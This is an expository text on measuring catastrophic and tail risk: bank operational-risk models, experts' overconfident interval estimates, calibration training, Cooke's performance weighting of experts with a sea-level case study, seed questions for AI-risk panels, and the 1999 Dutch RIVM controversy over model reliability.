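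Better controls should reduce a bank's losses, and Mignola and colleagues thought its capital requirement should reflect that. Suppose two similar banks discover the same weakness and only one fixes it. Under the new formula, both hold similar capital for many years, whereas a model could reflect the improvement at once, but only through forward-looking estimates, which are the easiest inputs to distort. Regulators also did not always allow this. Ames, Schuermann and Scott, in *Bank capital for operational risk* (2015), complained that the US version of the rules gave banks no capital relief for improving their controls, even though it tied capital more rigidly to models for operational risk than for any other risk.

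In building the models, banks learned things that did not depend on the 99.9th percentile. They examined every major process for what could go wrong and started keeping systematic records. *Practical Methods for Measuring and Managing Operational Risk*, a case study of a large financial institution, used its model to estimate how risk management affected profits. The results suggested that active management could save substantial sums.

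De Fontnouvelle and colleagues also found in the records that misconduct towards clients and in business practices tended to produce the most severe losses at bank after bank, while external fraud and employment disputes produced the mildest. Their formal tests could not confirm these differences from one year of data, but later evidence supported ranking misconduct first. It cost the banks in the 2008 exercise more than any other type of event, and it led to tens of billions of dollars in fines after the financial crisis.

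Most of the models' defenders wanted the rules changed. Peters and colleagues wanted regulators to standardise the modelling, and Ames and colleagues wanted them to fix the key parameters. Mignola and colleagues blamed the choice of the 99.9th percentile for results that were neither stable nor comparable, and suggested a standard that banks could meet. A regulator could, for example, ask each bank for its one-in-20-year loss, where the choice of tail made a difference of only 40%, and multiply it by a fixed number. Nobody could verify the multiplier either, but it would be the same for every bank, so no bank could choose it to suit itself.

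## Experiments on experts' 90% intervals and calibration training

The specialists who wrote loss scenarios for banks may have underestimated how much larger the worst losses are than merely bad ones. Psychologists have tested this kind of judgement since the 1960s by asking people for ranges around quantities that the experimenters can look up. A well-calibrated person's 90% intervals should contain the true value 90% of the time. *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, 2008) reports that they usually contain it between 30% and 60% of the time.

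### The classic experiments

The best-known results come from Alpert and Raiffa's *A progress report on the training of probability assessors*, which circulated as a draft from 1969. They gave ten questions to students on Harvard Business School courses who knew the basics of decision analysis. One question, which Graham, Harvey and Payne mention, was about the number of eggs produced in a year. For each quantity, a student gave a middle value, two quartiles and two extreme values. Alpert and Raiffa defined the extremes differently for different groups, and Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, a review of the field, list how often the true value fell outside them:

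| Extremes the students gave | Share that should fall outside | Share that did |
|---|---|---|
| 1st and 99th percentiles | 2% | 46% |
| 0.1th and 99.9th percentiles | 0.2% | 40% |
| Minimum and maximum possible values | 0% | 47% |
| "Astonishingly" low and high values | not defined | 38% |

Students asked for ranges that left a one-in-1,000 chance of the true value lying beyond each end missed it almost as often as students asked to leave one in 100. The true value therefore fell outside their ranges 200 times as often as it should have. A risk analyst who asks for a once-in-1,000-years loss may likewise get an answer much like the once-in-100-years loss, which is consistent with the bank scenarios.

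Giving people data does not necessarily make their ranges wide enough. In a 1973 experiment that Lichtenstein and colleagues describe, 31 people received historical figures with each of 14 questions. Before predicting consumer prices in December 1970, for example, they saw the quarterly figures from 1962 to mid-1970. Even so, 42% of the true values fell outside their 98% ranges. For 11 of the questions, a range from the lowest to the highest past value would have contained the true value.

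The wording of the request matters more. In 2004 Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman asked people for numbers such as the year of the first hot-air balloon flight. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (2020) reports that people who gave a single 80% range were more overconfident than people who gave a lower and an upper limit separately, with 90% confidence in each. In one comparison, single ranges contained the answer 39% of the time, and ranges built from two limits contained it 57% of the time. Soll and Klayman suggested that naming each limit makes people search their knowledge twice. Hu and Simmons (2023) call the improvement slight, and 57% is still well short of 80%.

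Overconfidence falls much further when people judge a range instead of producing one. In the two experiments in *Subjective Probability Intervals* (2004), it almost disappeared when participants stated the probability that a given interval contained the answer. In an earlier experiment in Lichtenstein and colleagues' review, 34% of the true values fell outside the 98% ranges people produced, but the share was 5% when others gave probabilities for particular values, such as the chance that Canada had more than 25 million people. Haran also captured more true values by having people spread their probability over the whole range of possible answers. An analyst might therefore do better to ask how likely a theft is to cost more than $100m than to ask for a 90% interval. But the analyst then has to choose the $100m figure, which may itself suggest an answer.

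### Specialists in their own field

McKenzie and colleagues compared 43 information technology professionals with 92 students at the University of California, San Diego. Half of the 40 questions were about the technology industry and half about the university, so each group was expert on one half. On questions about percentages, experts' 90% intervals contained the answer 44% of the time and novices' 41%. On questions about quantities, the figures were 43% and 36%. The experts' intervals lay closer to the truth, but on the percentage questions they were also narrower, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. Other students predicted that the experts' intervals would contain about 75% of the answers, and a board that expected the same would trust its specialists' ranges far too much.

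Few of those professionals would need to make such estimates at work, but people who do are often no better. McKenzie and colleagues cite studies in which 90% and 95% intervals from advertising, oil and investment professionals typically contained the true value 40–60% of the time. Currency experts forecasting exchange rates a day or a week ahead did about as badly.

Company executives did even worse. Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, in *Managerial Miscalibration*, collected more than 13,300 forecasts of stock market returns over ten years and found that the executives' 80% intervals contained the outcome 36% of the time. In a later set of 14,800 forecasts, reported by Benefits Canada, finance chiefs correctly expected an average return of about 5% a year but underestimated the spread, expecting a standard deviation of 5.5% when the actual one was 17.1%. These samples contain less evidence than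 their size suggests, because everyone who answered in the same quarter was predicting the same return, and ten years include only ten separate annual returns.

The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024) describes an analysis of 16,559 forecasts made since 1968 by economists in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly US survey. On average, the economists were 53% confident and right 23% of the time. Even when they were 100% confident, they were right only two-thirds of the time.

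Some professionals give ranges that are close to well calibrated. In two experiments, weather forecasters gave 75% ranges for the next day's highest temperature, and 27% and 21% of the true values fell outside, close to the correct 25%. Auditors' 98% intervals for account balances contained 93% of the true values, although the experimenters had trained the auditors and let them revise their answers. Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, list weather forecasters, experienced bridge players and racetrack bettors as groups that do well, and note that all three get prompt feedback. People who estimate the chance of a catastrophe get almost no such feedback.

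### The effect on a loss curve

In the example of the stolen customer records, the specialists gave a 90% interval of $1m to $100m for the loss. Suppose they are as overconfident as most people in these experiments, and the interval really has a 50% chance of containing the loss. Half of a bell curve lies within 0.674 standard deviations of its middle, so the standard deviation of the logarithm of the loss is

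ln(10) ÷ 0.674 = 3.41, instead of 1.40.

A $1bn loss, a hundred times the median, is now only ln(100) ÷ 3.41 = 1.35 standard deviations above the middle, so 8.9% of thefts cost more. With a 5% yearly chance of a theft, the chance of losing more than $1bn is 0.44% a year, or 1 in 225 instead of 1 in 40,000.

| True share inside the "90%" interval | Yearly chance of losing over $100m | Yearly chance of losing over $1bn |
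|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 400 | 1 in 40,000 |
| 86% | 1 in 290 | 1 in 13,000 |
| 55% | 1 in 89 | 1 in 300 |
| 50% | 1 in 80 | 1 in 225 |
| 44% | 1 in 71 | 1 in 160 |

All the rows keep the lognormal shape and the $10m median. Replacing the lognormal with a power-law tail raised the billion-dollar risk only to 1 in 4,000, so ordinary overconfidence can distort the estimate far more than the choice of curve does.

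An analyst cannot correct the curve just by widening it. A standard deviation of 3.41 would raise the average cost of a theft from $27m to $3.4bn, and nearly all of that average would come from losses larger than most companies could suffer. The analyst would also have to cap the losses, and choosing the cap is another judgement.

Lichtenstein and colleagues saw the same danger in the Reactor Safety Study, which described failure rates by their 5% and 95% limits at each level of the analysis. They warned that errors would compound if experts had set those limits too close together at several levels. This may be one reason Lewis's group later found the study's error bounds much too narrow.

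### How calibration training works

Calibration training aims to widen experts' intervals before those intervals enter a model. Hubbard's company sells an online course that takes three to four hours. Trainees give 90% intervals for facts such as the year of Shakespeare's birth. They also judge whether statements such as "Mars is farther away from Earth than Venus" are true or false, and give their confidence in each answer, from 50% to 100%. After each quiz they see how their confidence compared with their score.

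The course also teaches a test called the equivalent bet. The trainee imagines choosing between two ways to win the same prize, either betting that the true value lies inside their interval or spinning a wheel with a 90% chance of winning. Someone who prefers the wheel has less than 90% confidence in the interval and should widen it. Someone who prefers to bet on the interval should narrow it, and someone who is indifferent has found their 90% interval. Trainees then assume their answer is wrong and think of plausible reasons why. Because most people do not widen their first guess enough, the course teaches them to start with an extremely wide range and narrow it. Analysts can combine these exercises with Soll and Klayman's method by asking for each limit separately.

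The equivalent bet works only if people judge bets better than they set intervals. Kelly and Mandel report that, according to the course, most trainees prefer the wheel, which is encouraging. But in an older experiment, six people set intervals that were too narrow and a few days later still strongly preferred to bet on them. Anyone with that preference who used the test would narrow an interval that was already too narrow.

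In *The Failure of Risk Management and How to Fix It*, Hubbard (2024) reports that 90% intervals from more than 2,000 people contained 55% of the answers to trivia questions before training and 86% afterwards. If specialists improved that much in their own field, the billion-dollar risk in the table would be 1 in 13,000 instead of 1 in 300. Hubbard says training also improves real-world estimates, but his figures are for trivia, and he has a commercial interest in the result.

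Early independent experiments found smaller gains. Alpert and Raiffa explained the first results to some of their students, urged them to "Spread Those Extreme Fractiles!" and gave them ten new questions. The share of true values outside the students' 98% ranges fell from 39% to 23% in two groups and from 21% to 9% in another. In another experiment, 22 students practised over four sessions and cut the share from 39% to 12%. After training, the share was still at least four times the 2% expected from well-calibrated ranges. A 1981 version of Lichtenstein and colleagues' review, excerpted in Daily Speculations' *Calibration of Probabilities* (2023), concluded that training improves calibration "only to a limited extent".

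Kelly and Mandel tested Hubbard's course on 70 Canadian intelligence analysts, who answered 20 interval questions and 20 true-or-false questions about city populations before and after it. The analysts' intervals were too narrow before the course and better calibrated afterward. But on the true-or-false questions, the analysts were already underconfident and became more so. Those who improved most on one task were not those who improved most on the other. Kelly and Mandel concluded that the course had made analysts less confident in general, without making them better at judging what they knew. The experiment had no untrained comparison group, so practice with the first test may account for some of the change.

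A general loss of confidence can still be useful for people who always give ranges that are too narrow, but it could do harm elsewhere. Kelly and Mandel cite an analysis of more than 2,000 real intelligence forecasts in which the analysts were already underconfident.

The best evidence that training improves calibration on real predictions comes from a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, analysed 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 volunteers on 344 questions over three years. On average, confidence exceeded accuracy by only 3 percentage points. About an hour of training halved overconfidence over the following year, and training combined with online teamwork reduced it to 1 percentage point.

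Besides calibration, the training taught people to look up how often similar events had happened, average several opinions and use statistical models where they could. *Developing expert political judgment* notes that researchers have not yet isolated which parts worked. The forecasters also gave probabilities for stated outcomes, a format that already produces less overconfidence than asking for an interval. The tournament is therefore evidence for a package of training, feedback and well-framed questions, but it does not show that a calibration course built on trivia questions will fix a specialist's estimate of a loss.

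### From trivia to catastrophes

Training carries over only partly to other tasks. In *Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980), people answered 200 questions in each of 11 sessions, with feedback. Almost all of their improvement came after the first round of feedback, which suggests that they had learned a simple correction to the numbers they gave. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. More recently, Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice had 153 business students make 52 forecasts about American football. Less than 30 minutes of training modestly reduced overconfidence. The results suggest that general training can help in another field, although football forecasters find out within days whether they were right.

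People's ranges miss more often when they forecast further ahead. In a simulated factory, graduate students' 98% ranges missed 7% of the outcomes one day ahead, 24% two days ahead and 32% three days ahead, and the students did not improve over 17 simulated days. Weather forecasters, who predict the next day's temperature well, looked badly overconfident in a Swedish researcher's study of temperature and rain forecasts up to five days ahead. Lichtenstein and colleagues estimated that about 30% of the outcomes fell outside the forecasters' 98% ranges.

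Economists show the same pattern when they forecast years ahead. Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog, compared the uncertainty that professional forecasters reported with the size of their errors. The two matched on average for forecasts up to a year ahead but not beyond. Axios' *Forecasters get more overconfident the further into the future they look* (2024) gives the period as 1982 to 2022. This result is more favorable to short-run forecasts than the finding that forecasters were right 23% of the time, probably because comparing average errors with average uncertainty is a different test from counting correct answers. The tournament doesn't show whether training helps with long-range forecasts, because its questions covered events within months, such as whether Italy would default by the end of 2011.

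Calibration can't practically be tested for rare events. A calibrated person has an 87% chance of capturing at least 17 of 20 answers with 90% intervals, while someone whose intervals really capture 70% has an 11% chance, so a short quiz can usually distinguish them. But if an expert estimates losses that supposedly have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being exceeded, a short quiz is as uninformative as a bank's short loss record. An analyst would need about 300 questions that resemble the catastrophe to find out whether the chance is really 1 in 100, and there are not 300 past catastrophes. The same problem limits any scheme that weights experts by their scores.

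### Anchoring

Stark warned that a published figure keeps later estimates close to it. Tversky and Kahneman made this effect, called anchoring, famous with an experiment in which they gave people an arbitrary number and then asked what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. As Block and Harper recount, people given the number 10 estimated 25%, and those given 65 estimated 45%.

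That result makes it plausible that experts will stay close to any figure an analyst supplies, and boards to a published risk estimate. The size of the effect may differ, because specialists know more about the subject and readers have some reason to believe a published estimate. Moving towards a well-founded figure is learning. It becomes anchoring only when people give the figure more weight than it deserves, and nobody can say how much weight an unverifiable input deserves.

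Lichtenstein and colleagues thought anchoring might also explain why intervals are too narrow, because people may think first of the most likely value and then not move far enough from it. Block and Harper point out that the United Nations experiment does not test this, because the experimenters supplied the anchor. Some evidence counts against the idea. In one experiment, 8% of true values fell outside people's 98% ranges when they named the middle values first, and 16% when they started with the extremes. If people were anchoring on the middle, naming it first should have made their ranges worse. The people given historical price data also moved away from figures that would have served them well.

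Hubbard's advice to start with an absurdly wide range would make anchoring useful, since people who adjust too little would still end up with a wide range. Another remedy is to have people consider how they might be wrong. Hu and Simmons cite several experiments in which this reduced overconfidence or improved accuracy, but Kelly and Mandel note that prompting people for alternatives to their best guess has had little support. Neither remedy was designed for a reader who has already seen someone else's number. An analyst can at least collect each specialist's estimate before showing them any other, but a board that reads a published figure has no such protection against anchoring on it.

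### Language models

Some risk models of AI-assisted cyberattacks use language models as simulated experts, so the calibration of language models matters too. Hubbard asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for 90% intervals on quantities such as the international earnings of the top film of 2022. GPT-3.5's intervals contained the outcome 13.5% of the time. GPT-4's did so 60% to 65% of the time, slightly more often than untrained people's intervals did on trivia questions. Much stronger models have since replaced both, so these results are weak evidence of how current models would do.

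Hubbard also adjusted GPT-4's intervals statistically, and the adjusted intervals contained about 90% of 31 outcomes. With so few outcomes, the true rate could easily be 80%. Lichtenstein and colleagues had considered correcting human experts this way, but noted that an expert who suspects the correction may start to compensate for it, and that the correction works only if the new questions are as hard as the old ones. A model with fixed weights will not learn to compensate between questions, but a correction fitted to film earnings may still be wrong for the cost of a kind of attack that has never happened.

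## Weighting experts by questions with known answers

Calibration training tries to improve every expert. In the late 1980s Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, instead measured how well each expert judges uncertainty and gave more influence to those who do it well. This is the most direct reply to the objection that a model's inputs cannot be checked. Nobody can yet check an estimate of how much ice will melt by 2100, but an analyst can ask the same expert other questions about ice and check those answers. Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016), in *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments"*, argue that even where no measurement can validate a model, "we can validate the experts who assess the uncertainties".

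A seed question is one whose answer the analyst knows, or will soon learn, but the expert does not know. Cooke called his method the classical model because the analyst tests each expert the way a classical statistician tests a hypothesis.

### From ten answers to a weight

For each question, the expert gives a median and the low and high ends of a 90% interval. These three numbers divide the possible answers into four bins. If the expert is well calibrated, the bins will contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values in the long run.

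Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, sets out the scoring. Write N for the number of seed questions, pₖ for the share of true values that should fall in bin k, and sₖ for the share that did. The mismatch is

D = 2N × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ ÷ pₖ).

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a D at least this large by chance. With many independent questions, D follows the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, which gives that probability.

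Suppose two experts answer ten seed questions. For expert A, the numbers of true values in the four bins are 1, 4, 4 and 1, so

D = 20 × [0.2 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.05) + 0.8 × ln(0.4 ÷ 0.45)] = 0.89,

and the calibration score is 0.83. Nobody can do better on ten questions, because ten answers cannot split exactly into the right proportions. For expert B the numbers are 3, 2, 2 and 3, which makes D equal to 15.0 and the score 0.0018. B's 90% intervals contain four answers out of ten, much like those of the technology professionals whom McKenzie and colleagues tested. An expert whose intervals contained all ten answers, but always above the median, would score only 0.001, because a consistent bias also counts as poor calibration.

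A well-calibrated expert may still know very little, so Cooke added an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. For each question, the analyst finds the interval that covers every expert's numbers and the true value, and usually extends it by 10% at each end. If rₖ is the share of that interval lying in bin k, the information score is the average over all questions of

Σ pₖ ln(pₖ ÷ rₖ).

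The weight is then

weight = calibration × information if calibration is at or above a cutoff, and zero otherwise.

To complete the example, suppose that the interval runs from 0 to 100 on every question, and that each expert always gives the three numbers shown here:

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Low value, median, high value | 20, 50, 80 | 45, 50, 55 |
| True values in the four bins | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
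| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.0018 |
| Information score | 0.23 | 1.76 |
| Calibration × information | 0.19 | 0.0032 |
| Share of the weight with no cutoff | 98% | 2% |

B's information score is almost eight times A's, but A gets nearly all the weight. Calibration usually affects the weights much more than information does. In a typical panel among the 33 that Colson and Cooke (2017) examined in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, the best expert's calibration score was 890,000 times the worst expert's. Information mostly affects the ranking of experts who are about equally well calibrated.

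The analyst uses the weights to average the experts' whole probability distributions. Averaging the endpoints of their intervals is easier but misleading. If one expert's 90% interval is 10 to 20 and another's is 80 to 90, averaging the endpoints gives 45 to 55, a range that both experts consider very unlikely. When researchers combined the 33 panels by averaging endpoints and medians, 18 of the results failed a standard calibration test.

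The cutoff is meant to discourage gaming. Cooke proved that with some cutoff, experts maximise their expected weight in the long run only by stating what they really believe. The proof does not determine where the cutoff should be, so the analyst usually tries every possible level and keeps the one that gives the combined distribution the best score on the seed questions.

This incentive for honesty covers only the seed questions. Nobody scores the answers to the target questions, which are the reason for the study. An expert who wanted a low estimate of some risk could answer the seed questions honestly, earn a large weight and then understate the risk in the target questions. The method therefore protects better against overconfidence than against motivated answers.

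### Sea-level rise from ice sheets

In 2018 a team that included Cooke used the classical model to estimate how much the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets will raise sea levels. Computer models of ice sheets were too limited to settle the question, and satellites had observed the ice for only about 25 years. Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019) report the results in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*.

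The team held two-day workshops in Washington and near London for 22 specialists. Each specialist answered 16 seed questions about the field and then gave low, median and high values for the target quantities. The target quantities were snowfall, meltwater runoff and ice sliding into the sea for Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica, at four dates up to 2300, with warming of 2°C or 5°C. The specialists discussed the target questions but answered privately. On the second day they saw provisional results and could revise their answers, though few did.

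The team set aside the answers of one European specialist who had understood the three processes differently. Of the 21 specialists left, eight scored above 0.01 for calibration, six from the American workshop and two from the European one. The team used 0.01 as the cutoff, so the other 13 had no direct influence on the sea-level estimates. A cutoff of 0.399 would have given the best combined score but left only two people. The method left this important choice to the team's judgement, and they preferred wider representation. Their lower cutoff reduced the combined score only slightly, from 0.491 to 0.480, and made the ranges somewhat wider.

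| Warming by 2100 | Rise from ice sheets: median | 90% interval | Total sea-level rise: median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 26 cm | 3 to 81 cm | 69 cm | 36 to 126 cm |
| 5°C | 51 cm | 7 to 178 cm | 111 cm | 62 to 238 cm |

Bamber and colleagues concluded that coastal planners should consider a sea-level rise of more than 2 metres this century. Their estimates had a much longer upper tail than those of the United Nations climate panel. In 2013 the top of the panel's likely range for the ice sheets' contribution under high emissions was 35 cm. The corresponding figure from the specialists' answers, adjusted to the same conditions, was 94 cm.

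The team also avoided treating the processes as independent, an error that reviewers found in the Kansas laboratory's risk assessment. It asked the specialists, for example, how likely Greenland's meltwater was to exceed its high value if Greenland's loss of sliding ice had already exceeded its own. If the two were independent, the answer would be 5%. Including the specialists' answers raised the sea-level estimates by roughly 15%.

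A similar study in 2012, with ten experts and 11 seed questions, estimated that the ice sheets would add between 10 and 84 cm to sea level by 2100 with 3.5°C of warming. On a comparable basis, the upper end in the 2018 study was 73 cm for 2°C and 170 cm for 5°C, which suggests about 120 cm for 3.5°C. Bamber and colleagues attribute the wider range partly to research on how ice sheets might become unstable. Scores on seed questions show how well experts judge the limits of what they know, but good scores cannot reveal a gap that the whole field shares, such as the processes it had barely studied in 2012.

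### Performance weights against equal weights

In the early evidence, the classical model's weights, known as performance weights, looked far better than giving every expert the same weight. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that Cooke and his colleague Louis Goossens compared the two methods on 45 studies and found that performance weights scored higher in 44. But they tested the weights on the same seed questions they had used to set them, and with the same scoring formula, which gave performance weights an advantage.

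Cross-validation is a fairer test. The analyst sets some seed questions aside, calculates the weights from the rest, and checks how well the combined distribution predicts the answers to those set aside. Colson and Cooke did this for 33 studies from after 2006, using every possible way of setting aside about a fifth of the questions.

| | Tested on the same questions | Tested on questions set aside |
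|---|---|---|
| Studies in which performance weights did better | 32 of 33 | 26 of 33 |
| Typical score relative to equal weights | 3.4 times as high | 1.4 times as high |

If neither method were better, performance weights would outscore equal weights in 26 or more of 33 studies less than once in 1,000 attempts. The advantage is therefore probably real, but less than half as large as the original test suggested. Cooke has a stake in the result, although other researchers wrote the code for the test. Equal weights did better in seven studies, including the 2012 study of the ice sheets, where performance weights scored 12% lower.

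The score in the table multiplies calibration by information. On questions set aside, performance weights had about three-quarters of the calibration score of equal weights but twice the information, and 0.75 × 2 is 1.5, close to the overall advantage of 1.4. Colson and Cooke consider the loss of calibration small, since scores of 0.5 and 0.6 hardly differ on a scale where experts differ by factors of thousands. That is fair, but the whole advantage of performance weights on new questions still came from narrower ranges. Someone who fears false precision in the tail of a loss curve might reasonably choose equal weights and accept the wider ranges.

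Other researchers found less benefit when they set aside one question at a time. Robert Clemen, who first raised the problem of testing on the same questions, found that performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be due to chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but no significant one when they extended the test to 40.

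Cooke replied that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights, and illustrated this with a coin. One expert says that the chance of heads is 80%, and another says 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both have predicted equally well and get equal weights, so the combined forecast is 50%. If the analyst removes one tail from the record, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by four to one. The combined chance of tails falls to

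0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%,

and the analyst then tests this forecast on the tail that was removed. Removing a head has the opposite effect. Over ten tosses, the forecasts look about 100 times worse than they would with equal weights.

The bias is real, but the example also supports the critics. The coin is apparently fair and neither expert deserves more weight. The weights start equal, yet after a single toss one expert has four times the weight of the other. Any method that bases weights on a short record will sometimes give more weight to an expert who was only lucky.

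Performance weights also help less when no expert on the panel is well calibrated. In seven of the 33 panels, even the best expert failed the standard test of calibration. Performance weights outperformed equal weights by a factor of 1.54 where the best expert had a calibration score above 0.05, and by 1.14 where no expert did.

### Too few questions, or too many alike

The 33 studies used between 7 and 17 seed questions each, few enough that one answer can greatly change an expert's score. If one more true value fell below expert A's low value, so that the bins held 2, 3, 4 and 1, A's calibration score would drop from 0.83 to 0.31. Colson and Cooke found that weights became much steadier as they used more of the available questions, and they advise against relying on only one or two.

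More questions help only if they are different enough. Analysts often ask for the same quantity in several regions or years, so one unexpected event can push all the true values in the same direction. An expert who was wrong about that event then appears to have been wrong many times. Calleo (2026) shows in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* that the usual calibration score is too harsh in such cases. In simulations with related questions, a test meant to reject 5% of perfectly calibrated experts rejected up to 68% of them. In three real studies from the social sciences, 18 to 21 seed questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

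The effect on an individual expert can be large. If the ten questions in the example carried as much information as six independent ones, expert B's score would rise from 0.002 to 0.03. B would then score above the cutoff that excluded 13 specialists from the ice-sheet estimates.

Cooke defends the assumption of independence as a description of what a decision-maker wants, arguing that an expert whose intervals keep missing should not need to see the answers before widening them. Calleo replies that even an ideal expert would sometimes miss several related questions together. Cooke is concerned with an expert who has a lasting bias, and Calleo with one who has a single piece of bad luck. With only a small set of related questions, an analyst may not be able to tell which kind of expert they have.

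Cross-validation provides little evidence about whether the seed questions resemble the target. The questions set aside come from the same list as the others, usually concern the present or near future, and have answers that someone can find. A target such as sea level in 2100 is hard to judge because it lies far in the future and nobody can look up the answer, and people's ranges tend to miss more often as they forecast further ahead. There is some evidence that seed questions detect relevant knowledge. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* describes an experiment in which experienced teachers at a technical training institution had better calibration and information scores on technical questions than their students did. But that shows only that seed questions can distinguish experts from novices, and a panel on catastrophic risk would already consist of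 experts.

Performance weights are also largely untested on probabilities of events, which public arguments about catastrophes tend to concern. *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures* points out that the evidence for these weights comes from measurable quantities, such as a temperature or a cost. An analyst can learn something about an expert from ten predictions of a cost, but ten seed questions about very rare events are as uninformative as a short calibration quiz.

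### Seed questions for AI risk

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have weighted human specialists in AI risk by their answers to seed questions. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), for example, experts make estimates, discuss them and revise them before an analyst combines the results, but the procedure has no step for scoring the experts. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a practical obstacle raised at a workshop of 22 specialists: few people know both AI and a field such as cybersecurity well enough to give useful estimates. A panel of eight might shrink to three under a cutoff as strict as the one in the ice-sheet study.

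According to *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020), the best seed questions ask for predictions rather than past facts and come from the same field as the target question. For AI-assisted cyberattacks, an analyst could ask what share of a set of hacking tasks the next major model will complete, or how many AI-assisted intrusions a government agency will report next quarter. Both answers would be known within months, but neither is quite what a risk model needs. Jackson and colleagues note that performance on test tasks shows whether an AI system has a capability, not how likely or damaging its use would be. They also note that records of software vulnerabilities typically do not show whether AI played a part, so the reported number of AI-assisted intrusions might itself be a guess.

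Experiments on uplift would provide closer matches. Uplift is how much AI assistance increases an attacker's success, number of attempts or damage. Researchers can measure part of it by giving some volunteers an AI system and comparing their results on a task with the others'. Before the results appeared, specialists could predict how many people in each group would finish and how long they would take. These predictions would test the judgement that the risk model depends on, although success in a supervised experiment still differs from success in a real attack.

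Calleo's objection would apply to most questions about AI, because a single unexpectedly capable model could make every prediction on the list too low. Calleo calculates that if every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, the full set can't provide more information than about 15 independent questions, however many it contains. An analyst could reduce the problem by mixing questions about AI capabilities with questions about the number of attackers, victims' defences and the cost of past attacks.

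In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) used language models to simulate panels of specialists. They asked the panels to predict how often AI agents would succeed at cybersecurity tasks, after showing them the results of other agents. The two strongest models they tested were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. The simulated specialists' ranges were less reliable, containing the true value between 39% and 80% of the time, depending on the set of tasks. Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating them as calibrated intervals. They used the questions to test the whole procedure, not to give some panellists more weight than others.

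*Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) weighted language models by Cooke's method, though not for estimates of risk. The weighting gave the best overall balance of accuracy, calibration and resistance to unreliable models, but it was not best on every measure. Seed questions are easier to use with language models than with people, because a model can answer hundreds of them in an afternoon.

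*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) proposes tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, with more weight for the forecasters who do best, but calls extending this method to distant events an open problem. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 specialists and skilled forecasters about both near-term events and the risk of human extinction. After 38 of the near-term questions had been settled, the institute reported in *What did forecasters get right and wrong* that accuracy on them had almost no correlation with views on the long-term risks. Giving the more accurate forecasters extra weight would therefore probably have changed the group's estimate of extinction risk very little. Short-term accuracy may still be relevant to judging that risk, because nobody knows which of the long-term estimates were right.

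## Rating the evidence behind a number in Dutch and Norwegian practice

Even when nobody can score the experts, an analyst can rate the evidence behind each estimate and print the rating beside the number. Dutch government scientists adopted this practice after a public row over their environmental models.

### The Dutch controversy of 1999

On 20 January 1999 Hans de Kwaadsteniet, a senior statistician at the Dutch public health and environment institute (RIVM), accused his employer in the newspaper *Trouw* of making its figures look more accurate than they were. He had spent years trying to persuade his superiors. *Simulation Uncertainty and the Challenge of Postnormal Science* (Petersen, 2006) recounts that an accompanying interview led to the front-page headline "Environmental Institute Lies and Deceives". De Kwaadsteniet complained that the institute's yearly report on the environment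 contained too many model results that nobody had compared rigorously with measurements, mostly because detailed enough measurements did not exist. He thought the speed, clarity and internal consistency of simulations had misled his colleagues.

RIVM suspended de Kwaadsteniet. The institute replied that it spent a significant part of its environmental research budget on observations and had not left out uncertainties on purpose. Its environment director, Klaas van Egmond, called models "condensed knowledge" and argued that without them nobody could link sources of pollution to their effects. He added that politicians have to decide before research is complete. These are good reasons to use models, but de Kwaadsteniet had objected to presenting untested results as accurate.

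Others suspected that inputs were chosen to support a desired result. The radio programme Argos' *Betrouwbaarheid beleidsonderbouwend onderzoek* reported that anonymous staff at several research institutes had told the programme in 1997 about years of juggling with carbon dioxide emission figures. It also described how a minister had defended a new railway with a consultants' freight forecast, although the same consultants had produced another that was 20% lower.

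The affair reached parliament within days. In March, members of six parties proposed that each yearly report carry either an independent auditor's statement or a public letter from RIVM's supervisory committee on its methods, model tests and margins of error. The environment minister, Jan Pronk, doubted that the committee was independent, since it oversaw the institute. According to the record of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, one member said that a court had ordered RIVM to take de Kwaadsteniet back and that his new contract would have bound him to silence. In April Pronk reported, in Ministerie van VROM's *Brief van de Minister van Volkshuisvesting, Ruimtelijke Ordening en Milieubeheer* (1999), that RIVM's management had agreed to carry out the committee's recommendations. He said he would press the management to publish reliability margins.

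A margin of error covers only part of what can be wrong with a figure. *Exploring the quality of evidence for complex and contested policy decisions* (van der Sluijs, Petersen and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of fine particles in the air. Studies consistently linked them to illness and death, but scientists still disagreed about where the harmful particles came from and how they caused disease. A minister who saw only a narrow margin around the statistical link would not know that a limit on all particles might miss the harmful ones.

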